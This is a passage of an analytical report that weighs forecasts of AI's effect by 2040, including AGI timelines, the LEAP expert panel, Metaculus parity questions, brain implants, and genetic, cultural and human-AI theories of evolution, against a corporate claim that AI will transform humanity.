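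Real gains of this size can be hard to find in national statistics. Suppose support, software and marketing make up a tenth of all work, and AI raises output there by 25%. Total output per hour then rises by about 2.5%, or half a percentage point a year if the rise takes five years. An economist could easily mistake that for an ordinary period of faster growth. Some of the studies behind these averages tested models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the averages may understate what the newest systems can do.

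Evidence on jobs is thinner. HCAMag's *US could lose 10.4 million jobs to AI and automation* reports that American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI as a reason for 54,836 of them. That is about 5% of the total, and more than three times the number attributed to AI in 2023 and 2024 combined. The count isn't very reliable. It could be too high, because a company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, or too low, because a company that stops hiring graduates doesn't announce it. Yee and colleagues mention reports of slower hiring for entry-level programmers and analysts, whose tasks AI does particularly well.

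If all 10.4 million job losses in Forrester's forecast came through announced cuts that cited AI, the annual number of jobs cut this way would have to grow about 2.6-fold every year until 2030. The required growth is lower because Forrester attributes half of the losses to older kinds of automation, and many jobs would disappear without an announcement. Even so, Forrester's forecast, which sounds modest next to McKinsey's 57%, would require jobs to disappear at a much faster pace than they do now.

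Stanford HAI reports that in almost every business function, organisations expect larger workforce reductions than they have already seen. Those cuts may still come, but managers have an incentive to promise savings to their boards, and they would report the same expectations if they were simply too optimistic about the technology.

### Half of knowledge work by 2040

Alexander estimates both when AGI will arrive and the lag before it is widely used, so the two can be combined. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The lag runs from AGI's arrival until AI actually does at least half of knowledge work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it will be under 3 years and a 50% chance that it will be under 10.

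The probability of AGI rises from 50% in 2034 to 75% in 2045. If it rises evenly over those 11 years, it gains about 14 points in the six years to the end of 2040, so the chance of AGI by then is about 64%.

The chance that the lag is over by the end of 2040 depends on how many years remain after AGI arrives. If AGI arrives at the end of 2037, three years remain, and Alexander gives a 25% chance of a lag that short. If AGI arrives in the middle of 2031, nine and a half years remain, which gives 48% if the chance rises evenly from 25% at three years to 50% at ten. Alexander gives no number for lags longer than ten years, because he expects other changes to make the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. The simplest assumption is that the chance stays at 50%.

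If the lag doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, the chances can be multiplied.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Typical time left before the end of 2040 | Chance that the lag is short enough | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | 13 years or more | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2028–2034 | 25% | 9.5 years | 48% | 12% |
| 2035–2040 | 14% | 3 years | 25% | 3.5% |
| Total | 64% | | | 28% |

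Holding the chance at 50% after ten years is a little pessimistic. If the chance kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 61% after 13 years, and the total would be about 31%. So a forecaster with Alexander's views should give AI roughly a 30% chance of doing half of knowledge work by 2040, which is less than half the chance of AGI by then.

The assumption that AGI's arrival date and the lag are independent is doubtful. If AI reaches human level early because it has become good at improving itself, it will probably also be good at installing itself, so an early AGI would tend to have a short lag. In the extreme case where the earliest AGI always has the shortest lag, the chance rises to 43%, because the 43rd percentiles are the end of 2032 for AGI and eight years for the lag, which add up to the end of 2040. But an early AGI might instead have a longer lag, because it would reach governments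 and companies that had done nothing to prepare for it.

Alexander's definitions also lower the estimate slightly. He measures the lag from when AI can do 90% of knowledge work jobs, but AI might already be doing half of them when it can do only 60%.

The AGI dates may be out of date. Alexander wrote that he mostly defers to the *AI 2027* forecasters and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's, but by November Lifland had brought his date for a Superhuman AI Researcher about three years closer. But even if AGI were certain to arrive by the end of 2027, Alexander's lag would leave only a 50–61% chance that AI does half of knowledge work by 2040. With his original AGI dates and no lag, the chance would be 64%.

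## Panel forecasts of how much AI will matter by 2040

Scott Alexander's estimates imply roughly a 30% chance that AI does half of knowledge work by 2040, but they are one blogger's opinion and cover only knowledge work. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked several hundred people the broader question of how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of credit cards, electricity, agriculture or the rise of humans. This is the closest measurable version of the "transcendental shift" that NEORIS predicted.

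### The panel

The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members have answered a survey about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The same surveys go to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

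AI Impacts limits its surveys to published AI researchers, but Murphy and colleagues looked for people a policymaker would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, engineers who worked on leading models and think-tank staff. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on their lists completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those first invited but 28% of those who answered, while the share employed by top AI labs fell from 18% to 8%. The institute corrects for this by weighting the answers so that a lab employee counts about twice as much and an effective altruist about half as much. The weights hardly change the results, but they can't correct for any difference in views between the lab employees who agreed to take part and those who refused.

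Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes.

The institute scores forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score. For quantities, panellists usually give three numbers, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. If *q* is the lowest of these and *y* is the outcome, the penalty is 0.25 × (*y* − *q*) when the outcome is higher than *q* and 0.75 × (*q* − *y*) when it is lower. For example, if an expert's lowest number for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 is 9%, the penalty is 1 if the share turns out to be 13% and 3 if it turns out to be 5%. The penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount, so experts minimise their expected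 penalty by choosing a number they think the outcome has a 75% chance of exceeding.

These rules can't yet test a forecast for 2040. The institute hopes to learn whether people who do well on short-term questions hold different views about the long term. So far, the short-term errors have mostly been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, and that experts did too, though by less.

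### The Technological Richter Scale

The question about 2040 uses the Technological Richter Scale, from the statistician Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. The scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, roughly as the original Richter scale ranks earthquakes, so each level stands for a much bigger effect than the one below. LEAP asks for the probability that AI will be at each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040.

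The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7: technology of the month, year or decade | Windscreen wipers (5), video recorders (6), credit cards and social media (7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
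| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10: epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts see a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. Level 8 is the most likely single outcome, and level 10, the top level, has an 11% chance. But if each level has ten times the effect of the one below, as the words "decade", "century" and "millennium" suggest, level 10 accounts for about four-fifths of the total effect, weighted by probability. The scale is too rough to make that figure reliable, but a government that planned only for the most likely level would be ignoring most of the effect implied by the experts' forecasts.

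The institute first asked this question through LEAP in the summer of 2025, so it can track how opinion has changed. The average levels in the table below cover only people who answered both times.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of level 8 or higher | 63% | 70% |
| Experts: chance of level 9 or higher | 32% | 35% |
| Experts: average level | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters: average level | 7.50 | 7.89 |
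| Public: average level | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did and closed roughly half of the gap between the two groups. The public barely changed its forecasts. In 2025 it had given AI a 43% chance of reaching level 8 and a 22% chance of reaching level 9, both well below the experts' forecasts.

The share of experts who thought AI would most likely reach level 8, the same level as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%, while the chance they gave to level 9 or higher rose by only three percentage points. Individual answers changed much more than the averages. Over nine months, 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one and 11% lowered it by more than one. A full level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so about a quarter of participants changed their minds a great deal, but most of the changes cancelled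 out.

### What "transcendental" would have to mean

Whether the experts agree with NEORIS depends on which level counts as transcendental. If only level 10 counts, they give it an 11% chance by 2040. If level 9 also counts, the chance is 35% (24% for level 9 plus 11% for level 10). If a technology as important as electricity would count, the chance is 70%.

The phrase "humanity's evolution" suggests level 10, because that level's example is the rise of humans, which was an event in evolution. But NEORIS also wrote about "superpowers" that drive economic and social revolutions, which sounds more like level 9, the level that includes the Industrial Revolution. On either reading, the experts think the shift probably won't happen by 2040, and even 70% is well below the certainty implied by "will" in the press release.

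Level 10 also doesn't imply that human evolution will change. LEAP describes it as an event that "alters the fate of the planet", and AI could do that without changing human genes, for example by running the whole economy or killing everyone. The scale measures the size of the effect, not whether it is good. When LEAP asked about that separately, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. The next survey, which the institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people.

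The scale question is weak because nobody will score the answers. The institute told panellists in advance that it would not resolve the question, because the answer is a matter of opinion. In 2025 it instead offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations, so panellists lost nothing by giving a careless number.

The comparison with electricity also doesn't specify which period of electricity's history to use. At the end of 2040, ChatGPT will have been available for 18 years. Electric power stations had been selling electricity for about that long in 1900, when most factories still ran on steam. An expert who compares AI in 2040 with everything electricity has done since then sets a far higher bar than one who compares the two technologies at the same age, but both would record their answers under level 8.

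### Forecasts for 2040 that someone can check

LEAP's other questions about 2040 are narrower, but their answers can be checked. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to use 12% of America's electricity by 2040, up from about 1%. For comparison, Texas uses 13%. The median expert also expected 30% of American adults to use AI for companionship daily, up from 6%, and drugs discovered with AI to account for 25% of sales of newly approved medicines.

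All of these would be large changes. They would fit level 8 reasonably well, or even level 7, since social media also changed how people spend their days. None of them looks much like the invention of agriculture. But these are median estimates, so they leave out the futures in which AI does far more.

A quarter of experts put AI's share of drug sales at 10% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more. Murphy and colleagues divide this kind of spread into the uncertainty within each expert's forecast and the disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert expects a share of 20% and another 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The uncertainty within each forecast gives a variance of 10², or 100. The two estimates each lie 10 points from their average of 30%, so disagreement adds another 100, which is half of the total variance.

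Across all the LEAP questions that allow the calculation, each expert's own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance in the forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounts for 51%. So even if the experts all came to agree, about half of the variance would probably remain.

The forecasters disagree, but Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the views of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. This is surprising, since economists have a reputation for being sceptical about AI and AI companies for being enthusiastic.

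### A one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039

In the spring 2026 survey, LEAP also asked about AGI, which it defined in unusual detail. The system must be commercially available and may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

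The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, if it does, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Headlines that give 2050 as the experts' date for AGI omit the condition that panellists agree on AGI this century. There is a 20% chance that they won't, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2039 from 25% to about 20% (0.8 × 0.25). The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the experts' conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

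These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Three invented experts show the problem.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if before 2100 | By 2039, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Second expert | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Third expert | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 20%, but the median of the three overall forecasts is 12.5%. Other combinations of answers could put the overall median above 20%, so determining it requires the individual answers.

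LEAP's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042 date for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. One likely reason is that LEAP's definition mentions occupations as well as tasks, and AI Impacts gets much later dates when it asks about occupations. Another is that LEAP reports medians, while AI Impacts averages its respondents' curves, which can give an earlier date. The need for agreement probably also adds some delay. An expert who is sure AI will meet the definition in 2038, but expects colleagues to take five years to accept it, should answer 2043.

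The panel's experts give AI a 35% chance of mattering as much as agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of being AGI by 2039. One might expect AGI to have the higher number, since companies and governments need time to put a technology to use. Part of the difference may be that AI could have enormous effects without matching the best professionals in every office job. The rest may come from comparing a mean, the 35%, with a figure based on medians, the 20%. If a quarter of experts answered a single question with 80% and the others answered 20%, the mean would be 35% and the median 20%.

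### Why Metaculus forecasters say 96%

Forecasters on Metaculus appear far more confident about 2040. In November 2025, with about 2,800 people taking part, their forecast for *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) was 96%, down from close to 98% a year earlier.

The question describes an exam in which three expert interviewers spend two hours asking the same questions of a machine and three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students. Everyone may use the internet, but nobody may ask another person for help. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a small play-money market, uses the same rules with an earlier deadline.

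This is parity on a test, which is a much lower bar than LEAP's. A machine could match three students for two hours and still be a poor lawyer, because a lawyer has to remember what a client said months ago and notice when the client is hiding something. The exam also covers the subjects in which AI is strongest, so the main difficulty for AI would be questions chosen to exploit its weaknesses, such as unfamiliar visual puzzles. Manifold's traders gave AI a 74% chance of reaching parity before 2030, so a forecast of 96% by 2040 is not extreme.

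The headline 97.5% for Anthony's question in October 2024 was the median of 1,386 forecasts. The mean was only 83.2%, because some forecasters gave much lower probabilities. For example, if four-fifths had said 98%, the rest would have averaged 24%. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so they may also be more excited about AI than the people LEAP recruits. But even the mean is about four times LEAP's 20%, probably mostly because Anthony's question is about a two-hour exam and LEAP's is about every office job in the economy.

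Metaculus forecasters consider it almost certain that AI will pass this exam by 2040, but the experts think AGI as LEAP defines it probably won't arrive by then. How likely the "human parity" that NEORIS predicted is by 2040 therefore depends on whether it means passing the exam or reaching AGI.

### The dispute over the "slow" scenario

LEAP's best-known early result came from a different question, and the institute later corrected it. The first survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, does about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and runs robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, develops cancer cures and outperforms every freelance programmer. The institute reported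 that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

Within days, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) that the slow scenario was already close to AGI and that there was no option for AI that hardly improved. People who see only ambitious options may take the least ambitious one as a cautious guess. Bouchard pointed to an earlier survey by the same institute on human extinction by 2100. The median estimate of the risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds and were shown examples such as lightning strikes.

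One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panellists had to choose the best match, so "slow" included anything slower, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author also considered the extinction result a problem specific to very small probabilities. That seems right, since people have a much better feel for 23% than for one in 15 million. Progress has also weakened Bouchard's first point, at least for computer work, since METR now finds that the best models can finish week-long tasks. The worry about the choice of options remains. Giving half the panel a different set would measure its effect.

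Bouchard later raised a more damaging objection. The institute had reported the survey answers as the probability of each scenario, but the question was what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030. These can be very different. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

LEAP scores estimates of this kind by their squared error, so a panellist's best answer is the average share they expect. Suppose an expert thinks that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 10% will choose it if progress is not. An expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should then answer 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%, which is close to that chance. But an expert who gives it a 5% chance should answer 13.5%, almost three times the chance they give it. Many panellists probably didn't do this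 calculation and just wrote down how likely they thought each scenario was, so nobody can reliably convert the answers back into probabilities.

Bouchard and the blogger titotal persuaded the institute to change the report's wording, and it had done so by early December 2025. In the revised wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The Technological Richter Scale question has neither of these faults, because panellists give probabilities directly and the options extend down to technologies as minor as windscreen wipers.

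## Whether human evolution could change by 2040

Forecasters have published dates for human-level AI and for automation, and probabilities that AI will matter as much as agriculture did. None of these forecasts is about evolution as biologists define it, a change in inherited traits across generations. Futurists such as Kurzweil often use the word to mean a union of people and machines. Some researchers also use it for changes in what people learn from one another, and a few think that humans and AI could become parts of a single new organism. The likelihood of change by 2040 depends heavily on which meaning is used.

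### Genes

Natural selection changes a population when people with a certain inherited trait have more surviving children than people without it. Parents are on average about 27 years older than their children, so the 21 years from NEORIS's announcement to 2040 are about 0.8 of a generation. Roughly 70% of the people who will be alive at the end of 2040 were already alive in May 2019, so their inherited genes were already set.

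Plant and animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation, in which the response equals heritability times the selection differential. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. The selection differential, *S*, is how far parents, counted once for each child, differ on average from their whole generation. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint from 2020, divide the response by the length of a generation, *G*, to get the change per year:

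Δ*Z* = *h*²*S* / *G*

If the heritability of height is 0.8 and parents are on average 1 cm taller than their generation, their children will be 0.8 cm taller than they would have been without selection. Spread over a generation, that is 0.03 cm a year, or about 0.6 cm in 21 years. That estimate is too high for a new kind of selection that began in 2019, because it could affect only people born since then. They will make up about 30% of the population in 2040, so the average height of everyone alive would rise by 0.24 cm, which is less than people lose between morning and evening as their spines compress.

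AI could affect selection by influencing who has children. In a 2024 paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?*, the evolutionary biologist Robert Brooks considers how AI might alter people's physical, biological and social surroundings, and so who has the most children. He summarised the paper in an essay that Worldcrunch published.

Suppose AI companions lead a tenth of would-be parents to have no children, and these people are half a standard deviation less sociable than average. The remaining parents would be 0.056 standard deviations more sociable than their generation's average. With a heritability of 0.4, their children would be 0.022 standard deviations more sociable, which is equivalent to a third of a point on an IQ scale. Only a very large study could detect a genetic change that small, even though losing a tenth of all parents would be an enormous social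 change.

Brooks reaches a similar conclusion. SciTechDaily reports that he expects AI's effects on gene frequencies to be small compared with its immediate effects on people's lives and culture. He also warns that the direction and rate of evolution are hard to predict even in controlled conditions. Live Science also published the essay, under a much bolder headline, *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*.

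Embryo selection could work faster than natural selection. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have a laboratory test several embryos, then choose the one with the best genetic score for some trait. If the score explains a share *R*² of the variation in the trait across the population, it explains about half that share among the embryos of one couple, because siblings differ less than strangers. The best of five embryos has a score about 1.16 standard deviations above the couple's average, so the expected gain, in standard deviations of the trait, is

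1.16 × √(*R*²/2)

A score that explains 10% of the variation would therefore add 0.26 standard deviations, or 3.9 points on the IQ scale. This estimate is generous because it assumes five healthy embryos and a successful pregnancy from whichever one the parents choose. The effect on the population depends on how many parents select embryos this way.

| Share of babies born 2027–2040 whose parents chose this way | Average gain among all babies born in those years | Average gain among everyone alive in 2040 |
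|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 points | 0.0008 points |
| 1% | 0.04 points | 0.008 points |
| 10% | 0.4 points | 0.08 points |

The gain in the last column is small because people born in those 14 years will make up only about a fifth of the world's population. IVF of any kind probably accounts for less than 1% of births worldwide, so even the middle row would require nearly every IVF couple, and some others, to select for the same trait. AI might help by finding the relevant genes, but even if it produced a score that explained half of all variation, and a tenth of parents used it, the average in 2040 would rise by less than 0.2 points.

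Gene editing could make larger changes in each child, but it would start with far fewer children. Waring and Wood describe embryo testing and human gene editing as rare, though they expect falling costs to make them more common. If a million children were born from edited embryos by 2040, about one person in 9,000 would carry a change. Laboratories might one day grow eggs from stem cells, which would let them breed several generations of embryos without raising any children in between. Families who used this method would avoid the 27-year limit, but they would still be a tiny part of the population.

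AI could change the human gene pool quickly by killing people, since selection through deaths doesn't require new births. If a catastrophe killed half of humanity, and some regions suffered much more than others, gene frequencies would change that year. NEORIS presumably meant a more positive change.

### Brain implants

A merger with machines wouldn't have to wait for a new generation, because surgeons can operate on adults. In *The Merge*, Vance writes that Silicon Valley uses that name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. The closest existing technology is the brain-computer interface, which picks up electrical signals from the brain so that software can turn them into commands. By late 2026, four of the best-known developers had reported roughly 80 recipients in total, not counting people who had bought a device commercially in China.

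| Developer | Recipients | What the device is for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink (US) | More than 30 | Controlling a computer, phone or robotic arm | Cleared to start a pivotal trial |
| Neuracle (China) | 36 in trials, plus commercial patients | Moving a powered glove that grasps objects | On sale in China |
| Synchron (US) | 10 with the first version | Controlling computers and tablets | Enrolment paused for the second version |
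| Paradromics (US) | First recipient in June 2026 | Turning intended speech into a computer voice | Early trial, 10 patients planned |

All four companies are treating people with paralysis or severe speech problems. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, was paralysed from the neck down in an accident and wanted to send messages, shop and play video games. Paradromics' first recipient, a 68-year-old woman from Michigan, has a disease that makes her speech very hard to understand. According to Paradromics (2026), she chose her own words and talked to her grandchildren on a live phone call. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* reports that the device also worked when she only imagined speaking.

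At best, Neuralink's implants transmit data about as fast as a person using a mouse. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) relays company figures from January showing that an able-bodied person using a mouse transmits 8 to 10 bits a second, and that several implant recipients matched this. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, while ordinary conversation runs at about 150. These speeds are a large gain for someone who can't move, but a healthy person would undergo brain surgery to get what a mouse and keyboard already provide.

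These uses also send information only out of the brain. Kurzweil's merger would need a connection that also adds to a person's thinking, which is much harder than moving a cursor.

China was the first country to let a company sell an implant of this kind, but the implant, Neuracle's NEO, is one of the least ambitious. Its eight sensors sit on the membrane around the brain rather than inside the brain (Dhawan, 2026, *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*). Surgeons carried out the first commercial operation on 13 July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). All the trial patients improved at grasping, though to varying degrees, according to People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*. But NEO has so few channels that it suits only people with partial paralysis, according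 to The Insider's *Китай стал первой страной, одобрившей мозговой имплант для коммерческого использования*.

Hardware has also caused problems. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain slipped out of the tissue, and Neuralink had to change its signal processing to restore his control of the cursor. In November Synchron stopped enrolling patients for its second version because of a faulty cable between the implant and the electronics in the body, according to *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026). The company said the fault posed no danger to patients. Neuralink reports better signals in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh, and no serious harm from the device. These results are encouraging, but even Arbaugh had had his implant for less than three years, and a healthy 30-year-old would want one to last for decades. Shani Alexander reports in *Brain-computer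 interfaces are here but long road ahead* (2026) that many companies are now focusing on gathering long-term evidence.

On the last day of 2025, Neuralink founder Elon Musk wrote that the company would start "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Growth was much slower than he promised. Neuralink had 21 recipients at the end of January and "30+" in late November, which is about one new recipient a month. The November clearance allows only a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device, according to Silverman (2026), *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

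If Neuralink's total kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach about 13,000 by the end of 2040. If "30+" meant 35, the same calculation would give about 220,000, so the extrapolation is very rough. For comparison, 1% of the world's population in 2040 will be about 92 million people. Reaching that number from 80 recipients would take 20 doublings, or one every eight and a half months for 14 years. Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing and benefit their users much more clearly, took roughly four decades to reach a million people.

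For implants to be widely used, healthy people would first need a reason to want one. Developers would then need to show that the implant was safe for decades, make the surgery routine and bring down the price. Regulatory approval may not be the slowest step. Dhawan reports that China took an average of 180 days to approve innovative devices in 2024, and that the equivalent American route would average just over 300 at best. Trials take longer, and a risk acceptable for a paralysed patient may not be acceptable for someone who wants to think faster. Even if a suitable product went on sale at the end of 2035, surgeons would have to perform about 50,000 operations a day to reach 1% of the world's population by the end of 2040.

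A device that needed no surgery could spread as quickly as phones did. People could also wear AI in glasses or earphones and consult it all day. Whether that would count as merging depends on how the word is defined, since most people already carry a computer everywhere and are not considered a new species.

### Culture

*Trust and Cooperation* quotes a standard definition by Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, in which culture is information that affects people's behaviour and that they acquire from others by teaching, imitation and similar means. Culture evolves when some of this information spreads more than the rest. For example, a farming method that produces more food may spread because neighbours copy successful farmers.

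Waring, an economist, and Wood, an ecologist, apply the breeder's equation to culture as well as genes. The cultural "generation" is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. If people pass on a skill a month after learning it, and heritability and selection are the same as for a genetic trait, the skill changes 324 times as fast, because a human generation of 27 years contains 324 months. Waring and Wood also think selection can be stronger in culture, since learners can choose whom to copy but not their parents. They use the equation only as a rough guide. Cultural heritability varies a great deal between skills, and a badly taught skill may be lost when people copy it.

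Waring and Wood conclude that culture is overtaking genes as the main way humans adapt. Glasses correct poor eyesight sooner than selection could, and caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died. Most such solutions also depend on groups of people, such as the staff of a hospital. Waring and Wood therefore expect selection to act more and more on groups, until societies become something like organisms.

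They propose two measures of how far the transition has gone. The first is culture's share of the differences between people that culture and genes together explain. If culture accounts for 20% of the variation in a trait and genes for 40%, this measure is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33. The second is the share of the variation in people's evolutionary fitness that comes from the group they belong to. Both would approach 1 as the transition finished.

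Waring and Wood expect a much slower change than NEORIS does. In their preprint, they estimate that humanity has a long way to go and say that predicting the end date is beyond current science. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, which announced their 2025 paper in the journal BioScience, describes a process that extends deep into the past and may define the species for millennia, with any completion in "the far future". Waring and Wood also write that "Nothing about human evolution is inevitable", whereas NEORIS's chief technology officer spoke of AI as inevitable.

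The biologist Stephen Stearns suggested in 2007 that humans might be stalled partway through such a transition, partly because migration keeps mixing the genes of different groups. Waring and Wood instead take the loosening link between genes and culture as a sign that the transition is progressing. Since the same observation can support either view, measurements of Waring and Wood's two indices over time would be more convincing, but in 2025 they were still planning to collect the data. Researchers also disagree about whether the main change is still to come. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that groups of humans and their cultures became a new kind of organism more than 500,000 years ago, and possibly as long as two million years ago.

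If NEORIS meant cultural evolution, its forecast is almost certain to come true, because culture changes every year and AI is already part of it. But the forecast then adds nothing to the claim that AI will change society, and the LEAP panel's probabilities are a better guide to that. AI also can't have "triggered" a process that, on Waring and Wood's account, began long before computers existed.

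### Humans and AI as one organism

The boldest version of the claim comes from the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg. They start from major evolutionary transitions, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. The ancestors of all animal and plant cells arose this way, when two kinds of microbe joined and one became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

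Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reprints the opening of a 2025 paper, which argues that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists the signs cited for this. AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people train AI systems that then affect their behaviour, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. In one possible future, humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled the information. The institute calls the idea "still speculative", and neither it nor the opening of the paper gives a date.

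Rainey (2026) explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that, to become a new kind of organism, combinations of humans and AI would have to differ from one another, reproduce, and pass on their differences. Depending on AI would not be enough. People depend completely on language, but it hasn't turned them into a new kind of organism. Rainey describes three ways AI could become involved.

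- A large AI system that never reproduces could still influence which people have children. Rainey thinks this would mostly fall short of creating a new individual.
- AI systems could copy themselves, compete and evolve, then form lasting partnerships with people, as some microbes did with each other.
- Parents could hand down AI to their children. A government might give every newborn a system copied from the ones the parents used, so that the child inherited both genes and software.

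Inherited AI is the easiest of these to imagine by 2040. Rainey had already called some transitions of this general kind "imminently realizable" in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), since reproducing the AI would require only copying its algorithms to the child's device. He may be right that people could set up such a scheme soon, but if a country started in 2030, its oldest participants would be 10 in 2040. Selection would require some child-AI pairs to have more descendants than others, and at 27 years per generation, those descendants would not begin to arrive in large numbers until around 2057.

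Companies could go through generations much faster. Rainey suggests that a firm might store its routines, knowledge and training in an AI system that people could copy to start another firm. If the copies competed and the best ones produced more copies, businesses would begin to evolve in a roughly Darwinian sense. One round of copying a year would allow 14 rounds by 2040. This seems the most likely route to any measurable effect by then. Still, employees can resign, and they can have children whether or not their company succeeds, so they would be much less tightly bound to it than a mitochondrion is to its cell.

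Rainey also uses the mitochondrion as a warning. It lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus, and he sees nothing in evolutionary theory that guarantees humans would control a combined organism.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Extended Phenotypes, and the Bio-Evolutionary Anthropocene Hypothesis*, Rodrigues (2026) objects that humans and AI are not strictly interdependent, because AI depends on humans but humans can live without AI. That could change if people forgot how to run farms and hospitals without AI. But a city that would starve without lorries has not merged with them, and a society could likewise become helpless without AI by 2040 and still not be an organism.

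### What commentators mean by a change in humanity

Many people who predict that AI will change what it means to be human make none of these claims. Two large collections of such predictions come from Elon University in North Carolina, which regularly invites technology experts to write about the future.

For *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024), 328 experts answered at least one question between 4 October and 6 November 2023, and 166 of them wrote answers to the main one. The first of the five themes the researchers drew from these answers was "We will have to reimagine what it means to be human". The questions under that heading include how people will react when they rely on AI as an equal, and whether AI will become part of human consciousness. One contributor, the futurist Tracey Follows, worried about a crisis of personal identity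 and about whether anyone can still be the sole author of a creative work. These are changes in how people see themselves, which could happen within a few years without any change in genes.

For the second canvass, *Being Human in 2035*, Anderson and Rainie (2025) invited more than 2,000 experts and received answers from 301 between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025. Nearly 200 wrote essays. The experts also rated how much people's "native operating systems" would change by 2035.

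| Expected change in human capacities and behaviour by 2035 | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Dramatic: fundamental, revolutionary | 23% |
| Considerable: deep and meaningful | 38% |
| Moderate and noticeable | 31% |
| Barely perceptible | 5% |
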